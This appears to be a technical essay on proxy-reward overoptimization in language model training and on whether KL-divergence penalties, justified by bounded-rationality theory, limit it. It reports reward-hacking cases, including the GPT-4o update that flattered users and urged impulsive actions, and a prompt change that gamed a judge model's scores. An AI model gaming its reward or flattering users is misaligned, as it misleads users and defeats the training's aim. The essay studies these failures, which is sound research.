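# Information costs on deliberation as a limit on proxy overoptimization

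## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and KL divergence

Overoptimization is the loss of real performance that occurs when an optimizer raises an imperfect measure of performance too far. The problem is older than machine learning, but it is important there because the later stages of training a language model consist largely of raising a score that is always somewhat inaccurate.

One candidate remedy comes from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers with a limited capacity to think. One model in that theory gives the agent a default behavior and penalizes departures from it in proportion to a quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Engineers who train language models subtract a term of the same form from the reward, but they do so to keep the model from exploiting the reward's errors.

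### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward, V, is what the designers of a system want from it. They can rarely compute V, so they optimize a proxy reward, U, a score that roughly tracks V in the cases they have looked at. A school that wants its pupils to learn uses a proxy when it judges its teachers by test scores. Scores and learning rise together as long as the teachers teach. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how scores can stop tracking learning. A teacher can drill general test-taking skills, after which the scores carry less information about anything else, or can change the grades.

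For a language model the proxy is usually the output of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Direct user feedback can also serve as the proxy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. A thumbs-up is decent evidence that an answer helped, but people also give one to answers that agree with them.

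*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A proxy can be wrong without producing that regime. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if U equals V plus a constant, every score is off but the ranking of answers is still perfect. The proxy can also rise while the true reward stays the same. In a production system that Wahi describes, one prompt revision raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

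### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone leans on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant split this into four mechanisms in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with height and basketball as the running example:

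- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for noise. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who in the post's example is only 6′3″.
- Extremal: the relationship that held for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Taking up basketball will not make anyone taller.
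- Adversarial: someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

These differ in whether they can make the true reward fall. In the regressional case, the proxy U equals the true reward V plus independent noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if V and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)) for each unit increase in the proxy. If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy. The designer gains less than the proxy indicates, but further optimization never lowers the expected true reward.

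A true reward that turns downward therefore needs another explanation, either less well-behaved noise or a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model would learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. For extremal failures in particular, Garrabrant's post recommends regularization (a penalty on straying) and quantilization (choosing at random among the better-scoring options of a trusted distribution).

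It is hard to know when to stop optimizing a proxy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, expect the four mechanisms to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization increases. They add that weak optimization may give no sign of an extremal failure that stronger optimization would cause.

### Policies and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. For a language model the actions are the possible answers to a prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the starting point, usually the model as it stood before the reward came into play. The KL divergence of a new policy π from π₀ is the average, under the new policy, of the log ratio between new and old probabilities:

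KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over all actions a.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model can answer a prompt in three ways. One of them, C, is a rare "hack" that has the highest proxy score but is the worst answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
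| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose training moves the probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Answer A contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.49) = 0.010 to the KL divergence, B contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.49) = −0.147, and C contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.02) = 0.461. The total is 0.323. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. Nearly all of the divergence here comes from making C ten times as likely. Training raises the average proxy reward from 0.552 to 0.582 but lowers the average true reward from 0.743 to 0.710.

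The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Putting all the probability on an action that had probability p takes ln(1/p) nats. Making C certain would therefore take ln 50, or 3.91 nats, and each additional nat would be enough to make certain an action about 2.7 times as rare.

KL divergence is asymmetric. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.184 instead of 0.323. The difference is extreme when one policy never takes an action that the other does. A policy that drops C and splits its choices evenly between A and B has a divergence of only 0.020 nats from the reference, but a policy that gives any probability to an action the reference never takes has an infinite divergence. The training penalty uses this direction, so it penalizes new behaviour heavily and the loss of rare old behaviour hardly at all. Practitioners still speak of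 "KL distance", but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term is colloquial, since the quantity lacks the formal properties of a distance.

### Three things that go by the name of optimization pressure

In writing on overoptimization, "optimization pressure" can mean the effort spent on search (samples drawn or training steps taken), the distance moved from the reference policy, or the proxy reward gained. Writers often treat these as one quantity, but a large increase in one can easily come with little change in another.

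Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 nats for 60,000, so sixty times as many samples raise it by only about four nats. In Gans's example, drawing more samples can only bring the policy closer to choosing C with certainty, where the divergence is 3.91 nats. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the optimization pressure that different methods apply.

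A policy's KL distance from the reference also does not determine how much reward it gains. A model that switched from American to British spelling would move far in KL and probably gain nothing on either the proxy or the true reward. Wahi gives a numerical example with three equally likely outputs and a proxy that wrongly rewards only the middle one. A policy that shifts probability toward the first output is 0.280 nats from the reference and gets less proxy reward than the reference does. A policy that shifts probability toward the middle output is only 0.013 nats away but gets more, and the entire gain comes from the proxy's error.

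The direction of movement matters for the true reward too. In Gans's example, a policy with probabilities 0.84, 0.115 and 0.045 is 0.323 nats from the reference, the same distance as the policy in the calculation above. Its proxy reward is 0.605 and its true reward is 0.843, compared with the reference's true reward of 0.743. Two policies at the same distance can therefore differ in whether their true reward is higher or lower than the reference's. A limit on KL restricts how far a policy moves, but whether the true reward rises or falls within that limit depends on where the proxy's errors lie.

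### A price and a cap

Such a limit can take two forms. With a cap, or KL budget K, the optimizer maximizes expected proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K, which is how Aouad and colleagues set up the problem. With a penalty, weighted by a KL coefficient β, it maximizes expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, with no fixed cap on the divergence. Language model training usually uses the penalty. The penalized objective is also the quantity that a bounded-rational agent maximizes, where it is called free energy.

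For a fixed problem the two come to the same thing. At any price the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, and the policy that comes out lies at some definite distance K. A cap at that K would have selected the same policy. Gans's three answers give these values:

| Price β | KL (nats) | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
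|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | 0 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As the information cost falls, the proxy reward rises in every row of the table. The true reward peaks at about 0.6 nats, returns to its starting value by about 1.1 nats, and ends far below it. At first the optimizer gains mostly by choosing A over B, which is a real improvement. Once it almost never chooses B, it can increase the proxy reward further only by shifting from A to C, which has a slightly higher proxy score.

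This curve is one of several possibilities. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy overrates an answer that the reference policy already gives half the time. The true reward then falls from the first step, and no positive budget yields a better policy than the reference policy.

The match between the penalty weight β and the cap K breaks when the problem changes. Multiplying every proxy score in the example by ten does not change which answer is better, but β = 0.1 then produces the policy that previously required β = 0.01. The divergence rises from 0.20 to 0.91 nats, and the true reward falls from 0.824 to 0.784. A cap of 0.20 nats would have kept the policy unchanged. With a penalty, a large enough proxy reward can outweigh any finite divergence. A cap on the average divergence over prompts, as in Aouad and colleagues' formulation, still allows large departures on individual prompts.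 A policy may stay at the reference on ninety-nine prompts out of a hundred and diverge by a hundred times the cap on the last.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of language models use the KL term mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from a model that already follows instructions and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, people say which answers they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to those preferences. They need the reward model because people cannot rate answers as fast as training produces them, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard outline of the reinforcement learning that follows. The current model samples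 answers, the reward model scores them, a KL penalty is applied for divergence from the reference model, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the current model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The software estimates the divergence by averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the current model and the reference assign to the sampled text. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations used a KL penalty of this kind as of 2026.

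This loop can lead to overoptimization because the reward model learns from answers that people compared, and training then moves the policy toward answers outside that set. Lambert's examples of the results include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds overoptimization outside reinforcement learning, both in methods that train directly on preferences and in selection among finished samples. It reports that overoptimization can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

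In Gans's example, we can find the right budget because the table includes the true reward, but developers must choose β or K without knowing it. The theory of bounded rationality gives a reason to penalize KL divergence and a parameter for setting the size of the penalty, though the theory was about the cost of thinking rather than errors in a reward. Does a cost on deliberation give a principled and adjustable limit on overoptimization?

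## Bounded-rational choice with a price on information

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of AI, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average utility. The theory leaves out the work of finding that option. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) illustrate this omission with the task of finding a long straw. Anyone can find the longest of a handful by measuring them all, but in a large, unsorted heap it is more sensible to pull straws out at random until one is long enough.

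Ortega and colleagues reject the obvious repair, which is to subtract the cost of thinking from the utility and maximize the difference. They object that the new problem is another maximization over the same options, and usually a harder one. Solving it also takes thinking, and the agent would have to subtract the cost of that too, and so on without end.

Their own model describes an agent that cannot reason about its limits at all. The agent starts from a reference policy π₀ (they call it the prior), which contains whatever it already knows about good choices, and tries to maximize its utility U. At some point it runs out of time or energy and has to act on the policy π it has reached. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, add that an outside observer can describe this interrupted agent as if it had weighed utility against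 the cost of deliberation, although the agent never did so. In language model training, by contrast, the developers calculate the cost and subtract it on purpose.

### The free energy functional and its maximizer

The quantity that the agent appears to maximize is the free energy:

F[π] = Σ π(a)·U(a) − (1/α) · Σ π(a)·ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The first sum is the expected utility and the second is the KL divergence of π from π₀. The parameter α is the inverse temperature, or degree of rationality. Each nat of divergence offsets 1/α units of expected utility, so 1/α is the coefficient β from the training objective. Some papers write β for what is α here. Ortega and colleagues derive the KL form of the cost from axioms about search.

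The proof that exponential reweighting gives the best policy starts by writing that policy out:

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(αU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(αU(a))

Z is the average of exp(αU) under the reference policy, E₀[exp(αU)]. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives U(a) = (1/α)·[ ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + ln Z ]. Putting this into the free energy makes the reference probabilities cancel and leaves

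F[π] = (1/α)·ln Z − (1/α)·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero at π = π* and lowers the free energy everywhere else, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum is (1/α)·ln E₀[exp(αU)]. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which applies the model to assisting a bounded-rational agent, derives the same policy using a Lagrange multiplier.

The maximizer is the tilted policy. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds between two options:

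π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( α·(U(a) − U(b)) )

In Gans's three-answer example, A and B start out equally likely, and A scores 0.14 higher on the proxy. At α = 25, the tilt makes A 33 times as likely as B. The hack C scores only 0.02 higher than A, so the tilt multiplies its odds relative to A by only 1.65, and C stays rare because its initial probability was low. An option with zero reference probability keeps zero probability, however high its utility. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities.

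### From no deliberation to perfect rationality

Economists would call the maximum, (1/α)·ln Z, the certainty equivalent of the decision, which is the fixed payoff the agent would accept instead of making the choice. It moves between three familiar quantities as α changes.

- As α → 0 the agent has no resources. It follows the reference policy, and the value is the average utility under that policy, 0.552 in the example.
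- As α → ∞ the agent becomes perfectly rational. It chooses the best option the reference policy allows, and the value is that option's utility, 0.640. If several options tie for best, the policy divides its probability among them in their reference proportions.
- As α → −∞ the agent chooses the worst option, and the value is 0.480.

Ortega and colleagues use negative values of α, which would seem perverse for an agent's own choices, to model moves made by an opponent or an untrustworthy environment. For α near zero, the decision's value is approximately E₀[U] + (α/2)·Var₀[U]. A slightly negative α therefore lowers the value as the variance grows, as risk aversion would, and a slightly positive α raises it.

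For positive α, expected utility never falls as α rises. Its rate of increase with α equals the variance of U under the current policy, which cannot be negative. The KL divergence rises at α times that rate, so expected utility increases by 1/α per additional nat. Because α must rise to move the policy further from the reference, each additional nat yields less than the last. These diminishing returns hold for any utility function and any reference policy.

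In this theory, U is what the agent wants, so the information cost is a disadvantage and an agent with more resources does better. There is reason to keep α low only when U is a proxy for some other goal, as in Gans's example. Limiting α can then protect the designer even though it lowers the agent's utility, but the theory was not designed to predict when.

Ortega and Lee do find one kind of protection in the functional. Maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then lowers each option's utility, subject to a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the reduction. The adversary's best response is to make the largest reductions to the options whose probability has risen most in proportion to the reference, until every option has the same net utility. The tilted policy therefore hedges against utilities that turn out lower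 than they looked, but only against reductions this adversary could make under its penalty.

### Choosing by rejection sampling

Calculating Z means summing over every option, which would bring back the exhaustive search the theory is meant to avoid. The agent does not need Z, however. It has to take only one action, so it needs only one random draw from the tilted policy, and rejection sampling will produce one. The agent first sets an aspiration level U*, normally the highest utility attainable. Then it repeats three steps:

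1. Draw an option a from the reference policy.
2. Calculate the acceptance probability, exp(α·(U(a) − U*)), or 1 if that is smaller.
3. Accept a with that probability and stop. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

An option at the aspiration level always passes. One that falls short by 1/α passes 37% of the time, and one that falls short by 5/α passes less than 1% of the time. A larger α therefore makes the agent more selective.

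The method yields exactly the right distribution. The chance of drawing a and then accepting it is π₀(a)·exp(α·(U(a) − U*)), which is proportional to the tilted probability of a. Adding these chances over all options gives the probability that any one draw succeeds:

p = Σ π₀(a)·exp(α·(U(a) − U*)) = Z / exp(αU*)

The draws are independent, so the number needed follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, or exp(αU*)/Z. For Gans's three answers, with U* at the top proxy score of 0.64, the figures are:

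| α | Price β | Certainty equivalent | Chance of accepting a draw | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prohibitive | 0.552 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.595 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.616 | 0.086 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.622 | 0.029 | 34.5 |
| Approaching ∞ | Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.020 | 50 |

The policy with the best true reward in this group, at α = 25, takes about three draws. The perfectly rational policy takes fifty because it rejects every answer until it draws C. The agent can also draw answers in parallel. At α = 25, a batch of twelve contains at least one acceptable answer with 99% probability, and the agent can use any that passes.

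If the agent sets U* above the true maximum, the distribution stays correct but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp(α × the excess). An agent at α = 25 that knew only that scores cannot exceed 1 would need about 24,800 draws instead of three. If the agent sets U* below the maximum, it accepts every option it draws above U* with certainty, so it no longer distinguishes among them. The result is no longer the tilted policy, and Ortega and colleagues rule this setting out. If α is also very large, the agent accepts anything at or above U* and nothing below it, which makes it a quantilizer.

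### One million options

Ortega and colleagues tested the sampler on a choice among one million options. They set the options' utilities to the squares of a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, in random order, and used a uniform reference policy. They recorded 300 choices for each setting of α. As α increased, the average utility rose by less and less, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to α.

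Calculus gives nearly the same curves. When x is uniform and U = x², the expected number of draws approaches 2α as α grows, and the average shortfall from the maximum approaches 1/α. At α = 10 the agent inspects about 19 options and gets an average utility of 0.89. At α = 100 it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. Exhaustive search would take a million evaluations to gain the remaining 0.01.

The acceptance probability p is an average over the reference policy, so it depends on how much reference probability lies at each level of utility, not on how many options share it. The figure of one million therefore doesn't enter the calculation. Replacing each option with ten identical copies, each a tenth as likely, leaves p unchanged. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can divide options into finer ones without changing the search effort, provided that each original option's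 utility equals the certainty equivalent of its parts.

The result is very different if one option in the million has utility 1 and all the others have utility 0. At α = 10 the sampler then needs about 21,600 draws on average and still returns a worthless option 98% of the time. Returns to α also no longer diminish at first. The chance of getting the good option is 2% at α = 10, 50% at about α = 13.8 and over 98% at α = 18. Gains per nat always diminish, but diminishing gains in α are a feature of the x² example.

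This case also shows that the KL divergence and the sampler's effort are different things. Rearranging the formulas above gives

ln(expected draws) = KL(π* ‖ π₀) + α·(U* − E[U])

where E[U] is the average utility of the tilted policy. The second term is never negative when U* is at or above the maximum, so the sampler always needs at least exp(KL) draws on average, and it may need far more. In the case with one good option, the policy at α = 10 is only 0.19 nats from the reference, which would correspond to 1.2 draws. A small divergence can thus be the outcome of a very long search. Anyone who reads the KL term as a measure of thinking done should read it as a lower bound, at least for this algorithm.

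A second way to connect α with a number of samples leads to best-of-n. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) considers an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the largest number so far. Let F₀(u) be the probability that one draw scores at most u. The best of n draws then scores at most u with probability F₀(u)ⁿ. For a continuous score, this multiplies the reference density at u by a factor proportional to F₀(u)ⁿ⁻¹, or exp((n − 1)·ln F₀(u)). Best-of-n is therefore exactly a tilted policy with α = n − 1 whose utility is the logarithm of an option's rank in the reference distribution instead of its raw score.

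For the raw score, Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the tilted policy and the best-of-n distribution shrinks exponentially as α and n increase together. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because both distributions concentrate on the best option in that limit, so they would have to agree there. We can infer little from it about an agent that takes only a few samples. The urn is more useful for showing when to stop drawing. In their example, the balls are numbered from 1 to 10 and each draw costs 0.02. The expected maximum minus the total cost of drawing peaks at about 35 draws.

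### Decisions in several steps

The model extends to sequences of decisions without new assumptions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm in the KL term splits into a sum with one term per step. An agent can therefore solve the last step first, replace it by its certainty equivalent, and work backwards. If R(x|s) is the reward for taking step x in situation s, and sx is the situation that follows, the value of s is

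F(s) = (1/α(s)) · ln Σ π₀(x|s)·exp( α(s)·[ R(x|s) + F(sx) ] )

The best policy at s reweights the reference policy by the exponential in this formula. The agent therefore judges each step by its immediate reward plus the value of everything that could follow, and that value already accounts for the agent's future limits.

The inverse temperature α can differ from one point to another, which lets Ortega and colleagues recover the standard decision rules as special cases. With α → ∞ wherever the agent moves and α → 0 wherever chance moves, the formula becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for maximizing expected reward. With α → −∞ wherever the environment moves, it becomes minimax, the rule for playing against a perfect opponent.

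Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the recursion to problems with no final step, in which the agent discounts later rewards. They start from a hard limit K on the divergence and rewrite it as a penalty with weight 1/α. They treat the agent's uncertainty about its model of the world in the same way as its limits on action, letting its beliefs shift toward better or worse cases under a KL penalty with a separate coefficient. They prove that repeatedly applying the recursion converges to a unique solution.

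### Relatives and precursors

Bounded rationality comes from Herbert Simon, who proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. Later researchers disagreed over whether satisficing is optimization under constraints. With the rejection sampler, Ortega and colleagues take a position between these two views, since the agent follows a stopping rule and an observer can still describe the outcome as an optimum. Braun and Ortega (2014) also found that free-energy policies satisfy ε-optimality, a simpler standard under which an agent accepts any action within a small distance ε of the best.

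Ortega and Braun developed the model over several years. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they called the objective "free utility" and based it on an analogy with the work needed to compress a gas. According to Ortega and Lee, much of the mathematics had already appeared in control theory, in the economics of misspecified models and in robot learning, where Peters and colleagues used a KL term in 2010 to limit the information lost in each policy update. That last use is probably the closest to what language model developers do now.

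In control theory this approach is called KL control, following work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006. Todorov's controller changes a system's transition probabilities directly and is penalized for the KL divergence from its passive dynamics, the way the system would move if left alone. The approach was attractive because, with one fixed α, replacing F(s) by exp(αF(s)) turns the recursion above into a linear equation, which is much easier to solve than the usual Bellman equation. In KL control the randomness belongs to the physical system, whereas in Ortega's bounded-rational model it comes from the agent's limited capacity, even when the world is fully deterministic.

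Game theorists arrived at a similar formula without a reference policy. Wolpert's *Information Theory* (2004) considers an observer who knows only a player's expected cost. The guess about the player's moves that assumes the least beyond this is a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a move falls exponentially with its cost. Wolpert then interprets the entropy term as a cost of computation. He argues that this cost cannot simply be included in each move's payoff, because the player incurs it by working out the whole distribution. Quantal response models, which economists use to predict imperfect play in games, have the same exponential form.

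These game-theoretic models are equivalent to free energy with a uniform reference policy, and the choice of reference policy has a large effect on overoptimization. If A, B and C in Gans's example had equal reference probabilities, the tilted policy at α = 25 would choose the hack 62% of the time instead of 6%, with the same proxy scores and price per nat. The hack is rarely chosen in the original example mostly because the reference policy already gave it a low probability.

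Rational inattention, an economic theory that goes back to Christopher Sims's 2003 work, lets the reference itself adjust. A decision-maker observes a state of the world s and chooses an action. The cost is the KL divergence of the policy in state s from the decision-maker's average behaviour across all states. Averaged over states, this cost is the mutual information between state and action, a measure of how closely the action tracks the state. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, uses this version to study overfitting, treating the training sample as the state and the learner's output as the action. He notes that no value of the trade-off parameter is privileged, because different values correspond to different attitudes to risk.

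Researchers have also tested costs of this kind against behaviour. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the divergence from average behaviour to predict reaction times, with slower responses in states that call for a more specialized action. How well these costs fit human behaviour is not settled. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) fits a family of costs that includes mutual information to data from human subjects, and its estimate of the family's parameter is far from the value that gives mutual information.

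An adjustable reference suits a theory of attention, but it would remove a fixed one's protection against a bad proxy. With an adjustable reference, a policy that gives the same hacked answer to every prompt incurs no penalty, because the mutual information between prompt and answer is zero. Under Gans's fixed reference policy, always choosing C incurs a penalty of 3.91 nats.

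## Why deliberation should be priced by KL divergence

Developers could use many penalties, such as the sum of the squared changes in probability, to discourage a policy from moving away from its default. Researchers have defended the KL divergence as a measure of the work of deliberating, as a consequence of consistency conditions on choice, as protection against a wrong reward, and as a form of Bayesian inference. These defences rest on different premises, few of which concern errors in a proxy.

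### The work of deliberating

Ortega and colleagues derive the cost from a model of search in which an agent draws points at random from a reference set B until one lands in a smaller target set A. They assume that the cost of getting from B to A depends continuously on the conditional probability Pr(A|B) and is higher for less probable targets. They also assume that if the agent goes through an intermediate set, the costs of the two steps add up to the cost of going directly. Since the probabilities of the two steps multiply, the cost must be logarithmic, equal to −(1/α)·ln Pr(A|B) for some positive constant α. It is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, which is 1/Pr(A|B).

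An agent that changes its choice probabilities from π₀ to π performs a search of this kind. The total cost is the average cost of settling on an option plus (1/α)·KL(π ‖ π₀). Reversing the sign of the option-specific costs turns them into utilities, and the free energy follows. *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) describes the KL term as an unavoidable tax on changing one's mind.

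This derivation depends mostly on the requirement that costs add up across stages, and real effort often violates it. Suppose an agent has to find one option among 64 equally likely ones. If it draws options at random, it fails 63 times on average before it succeeds. If it can instead draw halves at random until it gets the correct one, then do the same within that half, and so on, it fails once per stage on average, or six times in total. The KL divergence is ln 64 nats, or six bits, in both cases.

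Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, drop that requirement. They define an elementary computation as a step that moves some probability from one option to another whose probability is already higher relative to the reference policy. Any quantity that rises with every such step counts as a cost, including KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which in the example equals the number of failed draws. For a broad family of costs that includes both, they prove that making a decision in one step costs at least as much as making it in stages. They also prove that KL is the only cost, up to a constant factor, for which the two are always equal. KL therefore seems to be the part of the cost that a better strategy can't remove.

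Gottwald and Braun show that KL equals the minimum number of binary decisions an agent needs to single out one of 2ᵏ equally likely options, but they leave the general case open. They also prove that the tilted policy's cost rises with α under every cost function that meets their definition, so a lower α saves effort even if KL is the wrong measure of it.

The main objection is that KL depends only on the policies before and after deliberation, while the amount of computation depends on the steps in between. A long search can end in a small divergence, as in the rejection sampler example. An agent can also look up an answer in a table and move several nats from the reference policy with almost no computation. One could answer the lookup case by including the table in the reference policy, where the theory puts all prior knowledge. But in language model training π₀ is a particular saved network,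 which need not contain everything the training process can use.

Ortega and Braun also offer a physical argument. Confining a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box takes kT·ln(1/p) of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, making the hack C certain in Gans's example would thus take at least 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, far less than any processor uses. Ortega and Braun give each kind of device its own conversion factor between information and work, and they leave for future research how information costs relate to the time and memory that algorithms need. Anyone who wanted to read β as the price of computation would need to know that relation.

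### Consistency conditions on choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a different defence that doesn't depend on any claim about effort. He derives the softmax rule, in which probabilities are proportional to exp(αU), from consistency conditions on random choice. The central condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available.

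Let ψ(d) be that ratio when the values differ by d. With three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂)

Pitis also requires better options to be more likely, so ψ must be increasing. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(αd). He then derives the entropy term, which corresponds to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, from a further condition that relates an option's probability to the value the agent would lose if the option disappeared. For other reference policies, he suggests adding the log ratio of the reference probabilities to α times the difference in value, which gives the tilted policy.

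IIA is convenient for an engineer, who can add or remove options without recalibrating the rest. It is unreasonable when options are near-copies of one another. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase the same answer. Softmax gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the other reply 9%, although the real choice is between two answers. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, and they usually handle it by grouping similar options and choosing between groups with a separate temperature. If the temperature between groups is twice the temperature within them, the paraphrases' share falls to 76%.

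A KL penalty can avoid the problem if the reference policy π₀ already accounts for the paraphrases. If π₀ gives ten paraphrases of one answer 5% each and the different answer 50%, equal scores leave the two answers at even odds. The objection then applies to the choice of π₀, which the axioms don't determine.

Some sensible methods also violate IIA. Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose under uncertainty, draws a plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. In Pitis's example, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with equal chances. Thompson sampling chooses a three times as often as b, but only twice as often once an option worth exactly 3 is added. Quantilizers violate IIA too, because removing low-scoring options changes which of the others fall in the top fraction. Since quantilizers were designed for safety, IIA can't be a requirement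 of safety.

Even if we accept all the axioms, they determine only the form of the policy. Pitis points out that no set of axioms determines the temperature, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward.

### Insurance against a wrong reward

Ortega and Lee's equivalence between free energy and a game against an adversary is more promising, because the adversary changes the reward. The derivation is short. Let C(a) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the utility of option a. If the adversary pays its exponential penalty to the agent, scaled as in Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, the agent receives

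Σ π(a)·(U(a) − C(a)) + (1/α) · Σ π₀(a)·(exp(αC(a)) − 1)

The adversary chooses C to make this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to C(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a)·exp(αC(a)), or

C(a) = (1/α) · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) )

At these values the penalty sums to zero, because the probabilities in each policy sum to one. This leaves the expected utility minus (1/α)·KL(π ‖ π₀), which is the free energy. In Gans's example at α = 25, the adversary lowers the value of A by 0.025 and C by 0.045, and raises B by 0.115, so that every answer is worth 0.595.

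This adversary resembles reward error in some ways. It reduces values most where the policy has raised probabilities most, which is where an overrated answer would do the most damage. The penalty is also weighted by π₀, so the adversary can reduce the value of a rare answer with little penalty. This fits a reward model that was trained on few such answers and may be badly wrong about them.

The resemblance is weaker in the details. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the agent's expected reward under a changed reward function is at least the free energy computed with the original one, if the change lies within a limited "robust set". Let Δ(a) = U(a) − V(a) be the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. By the formula above, the error lies within the set if the average of exp(αΔ) under the reference policy is at most 1. That average exceeds 1 if the proxy overrates even one possible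 answer and is right about all the others. To stay within the set, the proxy has to underrate other answers by enough to compensate.

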